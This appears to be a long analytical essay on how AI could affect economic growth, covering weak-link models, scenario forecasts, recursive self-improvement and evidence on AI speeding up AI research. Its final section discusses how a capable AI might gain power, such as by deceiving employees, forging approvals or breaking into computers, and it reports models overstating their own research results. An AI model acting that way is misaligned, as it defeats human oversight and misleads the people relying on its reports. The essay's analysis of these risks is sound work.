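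Total factor productivity is also easy to confuse with output per worker, which rises by more because firms respond to better technology by investing in more equipment. The OECD study *Miracle or Myth?* gives a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for total factor productivity and 0.4 to 0.9 for output per worker.

### Which inputs are out of date

Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affects 14 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, and assume that by the middle of 2026 people or firms were using it for 10 percent of the work on those tasks. That would mean AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of all work. Acemoglu expected it to reach 4.6 percent of the economy by 2034, so its use has not yet passed his estimate.

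His individual inputs now look weaker. The 14 percent comes from the use of one product, Claude, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, so 19.9 percent looks low as a limit for 2034. The profitability figure is based on the assumption that costs never fall, but the price of a given level of performance from a language model has fallen much faster than 22 percent a year. The most capable agents are still expensive, though, as the $150 limit per freelance project shows. The 27 percent saving comes from chat tools that helped a worker do a task. An agent that finishes the task alone could save most of the labour cost, or nothing if an employee has to redo the work.

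Readers can substitute their own values for all three numbers. With 60 percent exposure, 50 percent profitability, a 60 percent saving and a labour share of 57 percent, the gain is about 10 percent over ten years, or one point a year. Even if AI did every task profitably and removed the entire cost of labour, the formula would give only 57 percent over ten years, or 4.6 percent a year. But Hulten's theorem is about small changes, so it is no guide to an economy in which nobody needs to pay a worker for anything.

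### When tasks become free

Suppose an insurance adjuster spends 20 minutes on the paperwork for each claim and 40 minutes inspecting the damage. If the paperwork takes 10 percent less time, she saves two minutes in 60, or 3.3 percent, as the theorem predicts. Halving the paperwork saves ten minutes, the next halving saves five, and the one after that saves two and a half. However fast the paperwork gets, each claim still takes at least 40 minutes. A forecaster who still counts paperwork as a third of the job after each halving will overstate the gain by more each time.

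This adjuster can use the time she saves to inspect more houses. Jones and Tonetti consider a less favourable case, in which some tasks become free but the resources used on all the others stay the same. This would happen if clerks did the insurer's paperwork, because automating it would not add any inspectors. Output would then rise only if the insurer could substitute extra paperwork for some inspections. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily it can do so.

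In their model, each task contributes a term to a sum, and output is the sum raised to the power −σ/(1 − σ). When σ is below 1, a task's term shrinks as more of the task gets done, and it reaches zero when the task is free and unlimited. A task's share of the sum equals its share of costs. If tasks with cost share *s* become free, the sum falls to 1 − *s* of its old size, and output rises by the factor

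(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2 percent of US GDP, and to cognitive labour, which they put at a third of GDP. For cognitive labour at σ = 0.3, the factor is 1.5^0.43, or 1.19 (they report 1.18).

| σ | Software becomes free | Cognitive labour becomes free | Everything but 5% becomes free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
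| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, an unlimited supply of free software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Free cognitive labour would raise it by 19 percent, or about nine years of ordinary growth.

The second figure is low partly because the formula assumes that displaced workers stay idle. Cognitive labour is half of all labour in this example, so if all these workers moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the labour available for those tasks would double. The model would then give a gain of 48 percent at σ = 0.3 and 100 percent at σ = 0.5. Few accountants can become electricians quickly, so the true figure for the first years lies between the two cases. Anyone who quotes the 19 percent figure should mention the assumption that these workers stay idle.

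The last column covers an economy in which people always do 5 percent of the tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for decades include teaching kindergarten and sitting up with a confused dementia patient. At σ = 0.3, making the other 95 percent of tasks free multiplies output by 3.6, or about 9 percent growth a year if spread over 15 years. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which the two economists put at 0.5 percent a year in their simulations. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As everything else becomes cheap, spending shifts towards the work that improves slowly.

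The values in that column range from 3.6 to 8,000 solely because σ varies, so a forecast of rapid growth that doesn't state σ leaves out its most important number.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues calculate three scenarios with σ at 0.5. Anthropic, which has an interest in the subject because it sells the technology, published the study through its research institute. Korinek works there as an economist, and the estimate of how many tasks AI affects comes from data on Anthropic's own product. Anthropic says in *What will our economic future look like?* that it does this research to help make the transition benefit society. Large numbers could attract customers and investors, but Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios and publish every input so that readers can substitute their own.

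| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving where AI does the work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth in 2030 | under 2.5% | about 4% | 15% |

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* describes growth in the substantial scenario as roughly twice the normal rate. The model's normal rate is 2 percent.

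In the substantial scenario, labour is 60 percent of the economy, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, and people use it for 40 percent of the work on those tasks. A 36 percent fall in cost is 0.45 in logarithms, which economists use because successive savings then add up. The productivity gain is therefore 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 0.032. The exact solution, which allows for weak links, is 0.029. In the extreme scenario, the multiplication gives 0.144 and the exact solution is about 0.12, so Hulten's theorem is fairly accurate as long as AI makes tasks cheaper without making them free.

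GDP rises by 8.3 percent in the substantial scenario, far more than the 3 percent rise in productivity, because automation increases the demand for machines and data centres. The price of renting capital rises by 4.6 percent, and the authors assume that each 1 percent increase draws in 3 percent more capital. The capital stock therefore grows by about 14 percent, which adds roughly five percentage points to GDP. A forecaster who expects this much growth is also forecasting an investment boom, and should explain who will finance it.

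Workers do worse than you would expect from these totals. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI. Pay in other occupations is 34 percent higher, because AI makes everything except manual and personal work more plentiful.

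The scenarios differ most in how fast AI spreads. To get from 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026 to 4 percent at the start of 2030, use would have to double every 28 months. Reaching 12 percent would mean doubling every 14 months, and reaching 30 percent every nine or ten. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how quickly capabilities improve, how fast they spread and how large the gains are. But GDP will differ little between the scenarios until the end of 2027, so the share of work that people do with AI should show sooner which scenario is happening.

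The model has no robots, so AI never affects the 38 percent of workers outside cognitive occupations. The projections stop at 2030 largely for that reason. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent, but the model does not show how long that would last.

### The case for 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely", though they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They think the explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase Milton Friedman used about monetary policy. They also point out that Anthropic's own model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario.

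Their baseline of 4 to 5 percent is itself a bold forecast. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent, 15 years at 4 percent would leave output 34 percent higher than it would have been, and 15 years at 5 percent would leave it 54 percent higher. At σ = 0.3, free cognitive labour raises output by 19 to 48 percent, depending on what happens to the displaced workers. Language models alone could therefore produce 4 to 5 percent growth only if most cognitive work became very cheap by 2041 and most of the people who did it moved successfully to other work. New investment would make that growth easier to reach.

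Jones and Tonetti's own projections are much lower. In a simulation where machines improve at their average pace since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. Moll and Imas's forecast is therefore well above the sceptical end of the debate. The weak-link argument is compatible with their forecast of 4 to 5 percent but doesn't imply it, because that number also depends on how fast firms adopt AI.

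### Ways around the weak links

Firms can redesign production so that it no longer needs a scarce task, which would raise σ. An insurer that now sends someone to look behind the cabinets could give each customer a cheap leak sensor and settle most claims from its readings. Coey argues that companies have a strong incentive to aim research at whatever limits production, whereas innovation in Jones and Tonetti's model improves all tasks at once. He also doubts that figures estimated from 40 or more years of data still apply when AI has changed so much in the last few years.

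The evidence on σ doesn't settle this. Korinek and colleagues report estimates that range from below 1 to above it, depending on the method and on how broadly researchers define a task. But people have long had an incentive to remove bottlenecks. Anyone in the past century who found a way to teach or nurse with a tenth of the staff would have become rich, yet those services still need a great many people. Historical estimates of σ already reflect firms' efforts to redesign their work. AI may make those efforts more successful, but a forecaster who relies on a higher σ should be able to name tasks that production will stop needing.

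New products could also avoid the weak links, because some, such as a film that AI generates for a single viewer, might need hardly any human work. Jones and Tonetti leave out new tasks, such as repairing a computer, because adding another essential task to their model could reduce output. They count a new method as another way to do an old task, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and then a satellite-guided tractor.

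Such products add to growth in proportion to their share of spending. If they take 10 percent of spending and their output grows by 50 percent a year, they add five percentage points to annual growth. If they become so cheap that they take only 1 percent of spending, the same expansion adds half a point. Computers followed the second path after 2000, when their share of income fell. To avoid this, the new products would have to become more plentiful without losing their share of spending.

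The strongest reply is that robots could take over the physical tasks. If robots made the other half of labour free as well, the cost share *s* would rise to two thirds. The gain would then increase from 19 to 60 percent at σ = 0.3, and output would triple at σ = 0.5. These figures leave out the main effect, which is that robots could build more robots, factories and power stations, so the supply of everything people now make would no longer depend on the number of workers.

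*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast such an economy could grow. It uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how quickly machines could reproduce themselves without human labour. On this estimate, the economy could double in about a year, even with no technological improvement beyond full automation. This is a maximum, because it assumes the economy concentrates on the industries that matter most for building more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI able to replace human labour broadly could make growth about ten times faster. They examine nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules this out.

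Both arguments assume nearly complete automation. They show that weak links cannot hold growth down forever if machines eventually do everything, which Jones and Tonetti accept. Neither shows that robots will be able to do most physical work by 2041, so a forecast for that date needs separate evidence about robots.

The GATE model seems to require much less automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. The weak-link formula can produce a similar number if automation is fast enough. At σ = 0.5, making 30 percent of the economy free raises output by 43 percent. Spread over two years, that is growth of about 20 percent a year, but over twenty years it is less than 2 percent a year. Some of the disagreement between the models is therefore about speed, and judging a forecast requires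 knowing how many years it assumes a given amount of automation will take.

### What growth of 10 to 15 percent must assume

The forecast of 10 to 15 percent annual growth passes its test only if growth averages at least 10 percent a year over five years ending by 2041. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year, five years at 10 percent would leave output 46 percent higher than it would have been, and five years at 15 percent would leave it 82 percent higher. Given either gain, the weak-link formula can be solved for the share of the economy's costs that would have to fall to zero within the five years.

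| σ | 10% a year for five years | 15% a year for five years | 10% a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 59% | 75% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 45% | 53% |
| 0.75 | 12% | 18% | 22% |

Cognitive and physical labour together make up about 60 to 65 percent of the US economy. At σ = 0.3, five years of 10 percent growth would therefore require machines to do nearly all the work people do, at no cost. At σ = 0.5, free cognitive labour would be just enough for that growth.

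These figures hold the resources for all other tasks fixed, which is too strict. If every displaced cognitive worker found equally productive work within the five years, free cognitive labour would raise output by 48 percent at σ = 0.3. That is barely enough for annual growth of 10 percent and well below the 82 percent needed for 15 percent. Mass unemployment, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, would reduce the gain.

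More capital would help too, but it takes time to build. If the economy doubled both the labour and the capital for the remaining tasks, output would double on top of the 19 percent gain, which would be more than enough. Korinek and colleagues put the US capital stock at 3.5 times annual output. Doubling it in five years would require growth of about 15 percent a year, and therefore net investment of about half of GDP in the first year. Jones and Tonetti assume total investment of 20 percent of GDP, including the replacement of worn-out equipment. Foreign investors could supply part of the difference, but someone would still have to build the factories and power stations.

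Jones and Tonetti's second simulation comes closest to the forecast. In it, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and automation speeds up research. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, which would narrowly miss the five-year test. But US growth would first have to reach the simulation's starting rate of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate when they published it.

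Someone who forecasts 10 percent growth from language models alone therefore has to assume that σ is about 0.5 or higher, or that millions of displaced workers move quickly into jobs where they are just as productive. In either case, firms must also hand over almost all cognitive work within about five years. In mid-2026, they used AI for 1 to 2 percent of all work. Someone who forecasts 15 percent also has to assume capable robots, extraordinary investment or a still higher σ.

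## Whether automated research removes the limits

Forecasters who expect growth above 10 percent answer the weak-link formula by arguing that AI will do the research needed to remove the weak links. They expect millions of AI systems doing research to work out, for example, how to build a robot that can rewire a house or lift a patient. Most forecasts of a break with the past depend on this argument, and especially on AI that improves AI.

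In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Today's versions of the idea only require an AI system to match a good researcher, because a company can run many copies of it. The copies would develop a better model, copies of that model would do more research, and so on. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

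Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and this similar feedback loop has not led to runaway progress. The outcome of automated research depends on whether each round of improvement takes less time than the one before.

### When the loop speeds up and when it dies out

Economists often describe research with this equation:

new ideas per year = *q* × *R*^λ × *Q*^ϕ

*R* is research effort, *Q* is the existing stock of ideas, and *q* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent ϕ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they make the search easier and negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

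Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and ϕ at −2, using values from earlier research. With these values, when the stock of ideas doubles, the same research effort produces a quarter as many new ideas a year. The next doubling also requires twice as many new ideas as the last, so completing it in the same time takes eight times as much effort.

In the past, countries kept producing new ideas by employing more researchers. With AI, new ideas directly produce more research effort, which produces more ideas. The table shows how many months each doubling of *Q* takes if the first takes a year.

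| Growth in research effort with each doubling of ideas | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 8 times | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 times | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

In the top row, the AI researchers keep getting better, but the problems get harder even faster, so the feedback loop dies out. In the bottom row, all the later doublings together take another 12 months, so the equation gives an infinite stock of ideas after two years. A real laboratory would run into a limit the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of chips.

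The factor of eight is for ideas across the whole economy, and a single technology can be much more favourable. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But the number of transistors doubled about 20 times over the period studied, so each doubling needed only around 15 percent more research effort than the last. A forecaster who says that the loop will speed up should therefore name the technology and compare the extra research effort that an improvement brings with the extra effort the next improvement needs.

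### Jones and Tonetti's two simulations

Jones and Tonetti put this equation into their weak-link model of the US economy. Research receives a fixed share of output, and machines take over research tasks at the same pace as other tasks. Better machines raise output, higher output pays for more research, and the research improves the machines.

| | Machines improve as they have since 1950 | All machines improve as computers have |
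|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated per year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, infinite around 2060 |
| Strength of the loop, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |

The different results come mainly from one input, θ, which sets how strongly new ideas improve machines. It is 4.13 in the historical simulation and 9.96 in the computer-pace one. The strength of the loop is then

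Φ = (0.5 + 0.57 × θ) / 3

The 0.5 is the effect of ideas on people's own productivity, and 0.57 is the ratio of capital's long-run share of income to labour's. Dividing by 3 accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1.

However, Φ is a poor guide to timing. In the historical simulation, growth doesn't explode but would eventually settle at 19 percent a year. It rises so slowly that it is still only 2.5 percent in 2075. In the computer-pace simulation, the loop is twice as strong as an explosion requires, but the explosion still takes 40 years because the remaining human tasks hold output back until machines can do nearly all of them.

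If machines can never do some tasks, growth doesn't explode in either simulation. Jones and Tonetti tried a version in which people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, and growth eventually fell to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the historical simulation, the paths with and without such tasks look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could use growth figures from this century to tell which path the economy was on.

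The historical simulation is also very close to the dividing line. Jones and Tonetti give a rougher formula based on the automation rate, in which Φ reaches 1 when machines take over 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Their historical rate, estimated by ChatGPT, is 1.7 percent. If the true rate were half that, the formula would put Φ at about 0.6. The historical evidence therefore can't rule an explosion in or out.

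The computer-pace simulation starts in 2020 with growth well above the actual US rate, so anyone using it as a forecast should shift its dates later. If growth reached 4.2 percent in 2030, the explosion would come around 2070, long after the 2041 deadline for growth of 10 to 15 percent.

### Several loops at once

In both simulations, machines take over AI research no sooner than any other work. AI companies are trying to automate their own research first, which could make the feedback loop in that field much faster than the average for the economy. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek have worked out when automated research would then cause explosive growth. They treat research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Growth explodes if the combined feedback across the network outweighs the growing difficulty of finding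 ideas, even if no single field's feedback would do so alone.

A simple example with two fields, AI software and chips, shows why. In this example, each 1 percent improvement in one field leads to a further 0.6 percent improvement in that field and 0.5 percent in the other. With software alone, a 1 percent gain would lead to a gain of 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and the loop would die out. If both fields improve by 1 percent, though, each gains 1.1 percent in the next round and 1.21 percent in the one after.

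This condition makes an explosion easier to reach than a study of software alone would imply, but it doesn't account for how long each round of the loop takes. A company can deploy better software in a day, while a new chip factory takes years to build, so a loop that needs both can meet the condition and still progress slowly.

### Computing power for experiments

AI research consists largely of training models and seeing what happens, which takes a lot of computing power. OpenRSI, an early-stage project that tests AI research agents, lists one pre-training task that needs 18,432 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for each run. A laboratory with 1,000 of these chips could do about nine runs a week, however many researchers it had. Automated researchers would also need chips to run on.

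Thomas Kwa of METR applies the same reasoning to programming. If researchers spend half their time on code, and the other half is a strict bottleneck, then even instant coding can at most double their output. Lines of code or numbers of experiments can rise much further than that without research going any faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its staff were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that the company expected overall progress to lag behind those measures.

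Better researchers might speed up research by wasting fewer experiments. If an AI system chose its experiments so well that it learned as much from three runs as people learn from nine, research would go three times as fast on the same chips. For research to keep accelerating this way, the system would have to keep improving its choices, and nobody knows how much they can improve. Discoveries that reduce the computation needed for training also allow more runs on the same chips.

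### Skills that need the outside world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that automated research would produce an AI that is good at much besides AI research, even with enough computing power. Reed argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without access to them, and that most problems are outside the data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. In Reed's view, an isolated AI that improved itself against tests would get better at the tests, but not necessarily at problems outside them.

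Reed's argument starts from how uneven current models are. They excel at programming partly because the internet is full of programs, whereas for most work it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from such material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion but doesn't play it well. Companies fill such gaps with practice environments, and one supplier, Mechanize, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to correct a single failure.

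Reed answers the obvious replies. AI systems might learn from far less data, but for many tasks no data exists. They might practise in simulations, but they couldn't tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar task was accurate. As a warning, he cites a popular programming test on which the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Some facts also don't exist until people act. For example, customers' response to a new product depends on choices they haven't made yet.

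The remaining reply is that, with continual learning, a model could leave the data centre with little practice and catch up by learning quickly on the job. Reed thinks researchers would need a varied set of real problems to develop such a model. Some newer evidence goes against him. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, improved substantially over ten plays of a board game, which no earlier model had done. But they needed the game to practise on, so the result weakens Reed's argument about the speed of learning more than his argument about access to real problems.

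Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and he still expects superintelligence to come, though through slow and expensive use in the real economy. AI companies are less isolated than his data centre, since more than a billion people already use their products, and automated engineers could build thousands of practice environments at once. His argument also does not rule out the loop, because AI research gets feedback inside the data centre, where a researcher can see within days whether a new training method works.

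The limit is serious for economic growth, though. AI that can research AI and do office work but can't learn nursing or construction amounts to free cognitive labour, which is worth 19 to 48 percent of output under the weak-link formula when σ is 0.3. To add more than that, the loop has to produce robots and the skills to run them, and those skills take practice in real buildings.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

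The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. The team tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, which implies that progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace.

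The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. Given the uncertainty, 1.97 is not really different from 2.

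In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent it. But a doubling in the pace of AI research would look the same in the first months of an explosion driven by self-improvement as after a one-time gain from better tools. Telling the two apart will require seeing the next few generations of models.

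OpenAI's figures also show a break from the earlier trend in 2026. The company measured how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predict text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Equal reductions in error need not bring equal gains in ability, so this doesn't mean that progress is seven times as fast. The trend alone also can't show how much of the speedup came from AI's help rather than from better data or more computing power. Epoch AI likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautions that progress in other abilities may not have sped up.

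By September OpenAI believed it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. The company wants a full automated researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen reports that its agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for inference, which means running finished models. Some researchers' agents used up to $23,000 of computing in a day. At that rate, one researcher's agents would use almost $6 million of computing in 250 working days, so the company must either expect a great deal from them or be paying for a lot of wasted work.

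### Tests of AI as the researcher

Company data mix the work of people and AI. Evaluators test what AI can do by itself by giving it a research problem to work on without help. In METR's November report, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks relevant to AI research. The models did worse on tasks that required judgment, such as designing new evaluations. Newsroom America reports that they were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

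In October Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, chose a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and they used models that had never seen the paper describing it. The agents could run experiments with thousands of dollars of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence that models can invent one. The test also covers just one discovery, which may have been unusually hard or easy for a model to find.

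These failures are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic. If people choose the questions and recognise good answers while agents write the code and run the experiments, research goes faster until the human part limits its speed. On this reading, progress will level off unless models also acquire judgment. But the tests cover few problems, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to the two models that Epoch tested on the unseen method.

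### What would show that the loop has closed

The clearest sign would be that each halving of the computing power needed for a given level of performance took less time than the last, while the company kept its human research staff and its computing power for experiments constant. Intervals of 12, 8 and 5 months would mean that AI's contribution was growing faster than the problems were getting harder. Intervals of 12, 6 and 6 months would mean that AI had doubled the pace once, as a good tool might. No company holds its staff and computing power constant, so an evaluator would have to adjust for changes in both, and would need permission to publish the figures.

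A version of Epoch's test could show the same thing on a smaller scale. A model would look for improvements in, say, ten areas where people had made discoveries it had never seen. Researchers would then use only the model's findings to train a successor on the same computing budget, and test it on ten new areas. AI would be improving AI if the average score rose from 15 percent of the human gain to 25 percent and then 45 percent over three generations, with no human ideas added.

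Testing whether automated research removes the limits on the economy requires a separate measurement, on work the models have not practised. An insurer could repeat its test on claims about new products with each generation of models, and a builder could test each generation of robots on unfamiliar houses. If the research intervals shrank but these results improved no faster than before, AI would be speeding up its own development inside the AI companies without removing the limits on the wider economy.

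## Why capability is not the same as power

If AI research speeds itself up, AI systems will become more capable, but that alone doesn't show that they will take control. Suppose an insurer uses a language-model agent that judges 99 percent of claims correctly but can only send its opinion to an employee. The insurer also has a twenty-year-old program that checks policy dates and pays up to $5,000 on each claim that passes, and it handles 1,000 claims a day. The agent is far more capable, but the old program has more power, since a fault in it could give away $5 million in a day. It has that power because the insurer connected it to a bank account. Anyone who forecasts that AI will take control has to explain how an AI system would get such connections and why people could not remove them.

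### The missing step

David Chapman complains in *Better without AI* that writers on AI risk assume superintelligence would bring superpowers, but rarely examine which powers or how they would work, and never in detail.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps how people reason about AI risk, shows how speakers usually get from capability to power. In six of the arguments it collected, AI overtakes human intelligence, a far more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, and people therefore cannot control it. These arguments leave out what the AI would do and what means it would use. Another 14 arguments add that the AI pursues its own goals and gathers resources to serve them. That motive explains why it might try to displace people, but it succeeds only because the speakers assume it is "sufficiently capable".

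A definition can hide the gap between capability and power. *The Problem*, an essay that presents superintelligence as an extreme danger, defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". An AI with superior military capacity could presumably win a war, so the definition already contains most of the conclusion. But military capacity includes weapons, fuel and soldiers who follow orders, and an AI that plans battles brilliantly may have none of these. Readers can check for this mistake by replacing "superintelligent" with a description of what the system can do and what people have connected it to, then seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

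Cal Newport, in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, calls self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss dramatic scenarios without technical details. This is too harsh on the feedback loop in AI research, which economists have modelled and evaluators have begun to measure. It is fairer as a criticism of the inference from better AI to AI control, because a feedback loop inside a company produces a more capable model without connecting it to an army or a power grid.

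### What made people powerful

The usual argument for superpowers is an analogy with chimpanzees. People are more intelligent than chimpanzees and control the chimpanzees' future, so something more intelligent than people would control ours. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls the analogy "pretty compelling" before questioning it. The paper cites Yudkowsky's use of it against the AI researcher François Chollet.

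Chapman answers that for hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. The technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through culture. The industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from a rise in innate intelligence.

He exaggerates the weakness of early humans, who used fire, hunted large animals and reached Australia long before anyone farmed. Human brains are also about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and culture could hardly have accumulated without language. Still, the history does show that humans with the same brains can have very different amounts of power, so intelligence alone does not determine a species' power.

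In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from what other people discovered, built and shared.

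Grace's second example is the Manhattan Project, which took about 100,000 people several years, even with a genius like the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Forecasters who expect one somewhat superhuman AI to invent better weapons than a whole society should compare it with the entire project rather than with a single person.

The best reply is that AI systems can work together. If the project took 100,000 people three years, it used 300,000 years of work. A single AI ten times as productive as a person would need 30,000 years, but 100,000 copies of it would need less than four months. If people became powerful by pooling their discoveries, copies that share what they learn may gain the same advantage. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, which could give them an even greater advantage than the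 chimpanzee analogy implies.

But this calculation treats all the work as thinking. More than 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost went on building factories and producing uranium and plutonium. The copies would still need a site, electricity, and either workers or robots, and someone would have to provide these resources or fail to stop the copies from taking them. Chapman and Grace therefore have a strong case against the lone genius machine, but a weaker one against a large population of AI systems.

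### Tools and position

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor aim to unpack intelligence into "distinct underlying concepts, capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They argue that people gained power more through technology than through biology, so AI should be compared with people who use AI.

Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, describes a diagram that contrasts the usual view of AI with that of the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. In the usual view, greater capability means greater power, so safety depends on the AI's goals. In the newsletter's view, institutions, incentives and rules determine how much power a capable system gets. For example, a company can give an excellent model read-only access, or require two employees to approve each large payment. *AI as Normal Technology* adds that many limits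 on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

Grace lists other sources of power that AI systems may lack, including money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness. An AI that does valuable work earns money for its owner, and it cannot vote or own property. She also cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. This is weak evidence about AI, because the estimate is based on people, who mostly obey the law and cannot copy themselves.

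The AI Futures Project replies that self-improvement will produce models so capable that calculations about what AI cannot do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design does not remove external bottlenecks, though they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Both sides leave out part of the argument. External limits have to be enforced, and a capable system might get past them by earning money, breaking into computers or persuading an employee to give it access, so capability can sometimes help a system gain power. But the AI Futures Project's reply doesn't explain why a particular limit would fail. If a payment needs two signatures, even a brilliant model can't make it without deceiving both people, forging their approval or finding another way to pay.

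Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. There is some evidence against the prediction about persuasion. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to influence them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at steering them to wrong answers, which reduced their earnings. But the human persuaders were not trained experts, and losing a quiz bonus is much less serious than giving away a company's passwords.

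Other AI systems may also limit the power of a highly capable one. In Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, a reader quotes his prediction that there will be no "singleton", a single agent that controls the world. Lee expects "a pluralistic and competitive economy" much like the present one. Ten rival systems working together could probably restrain a system twice as capable as each of them, but probably not one that automated research had made 1,000 times as capable. Lee's prediction therefore depends on the size of the leader's advantage and on whether the rivals' owners would cooperate.

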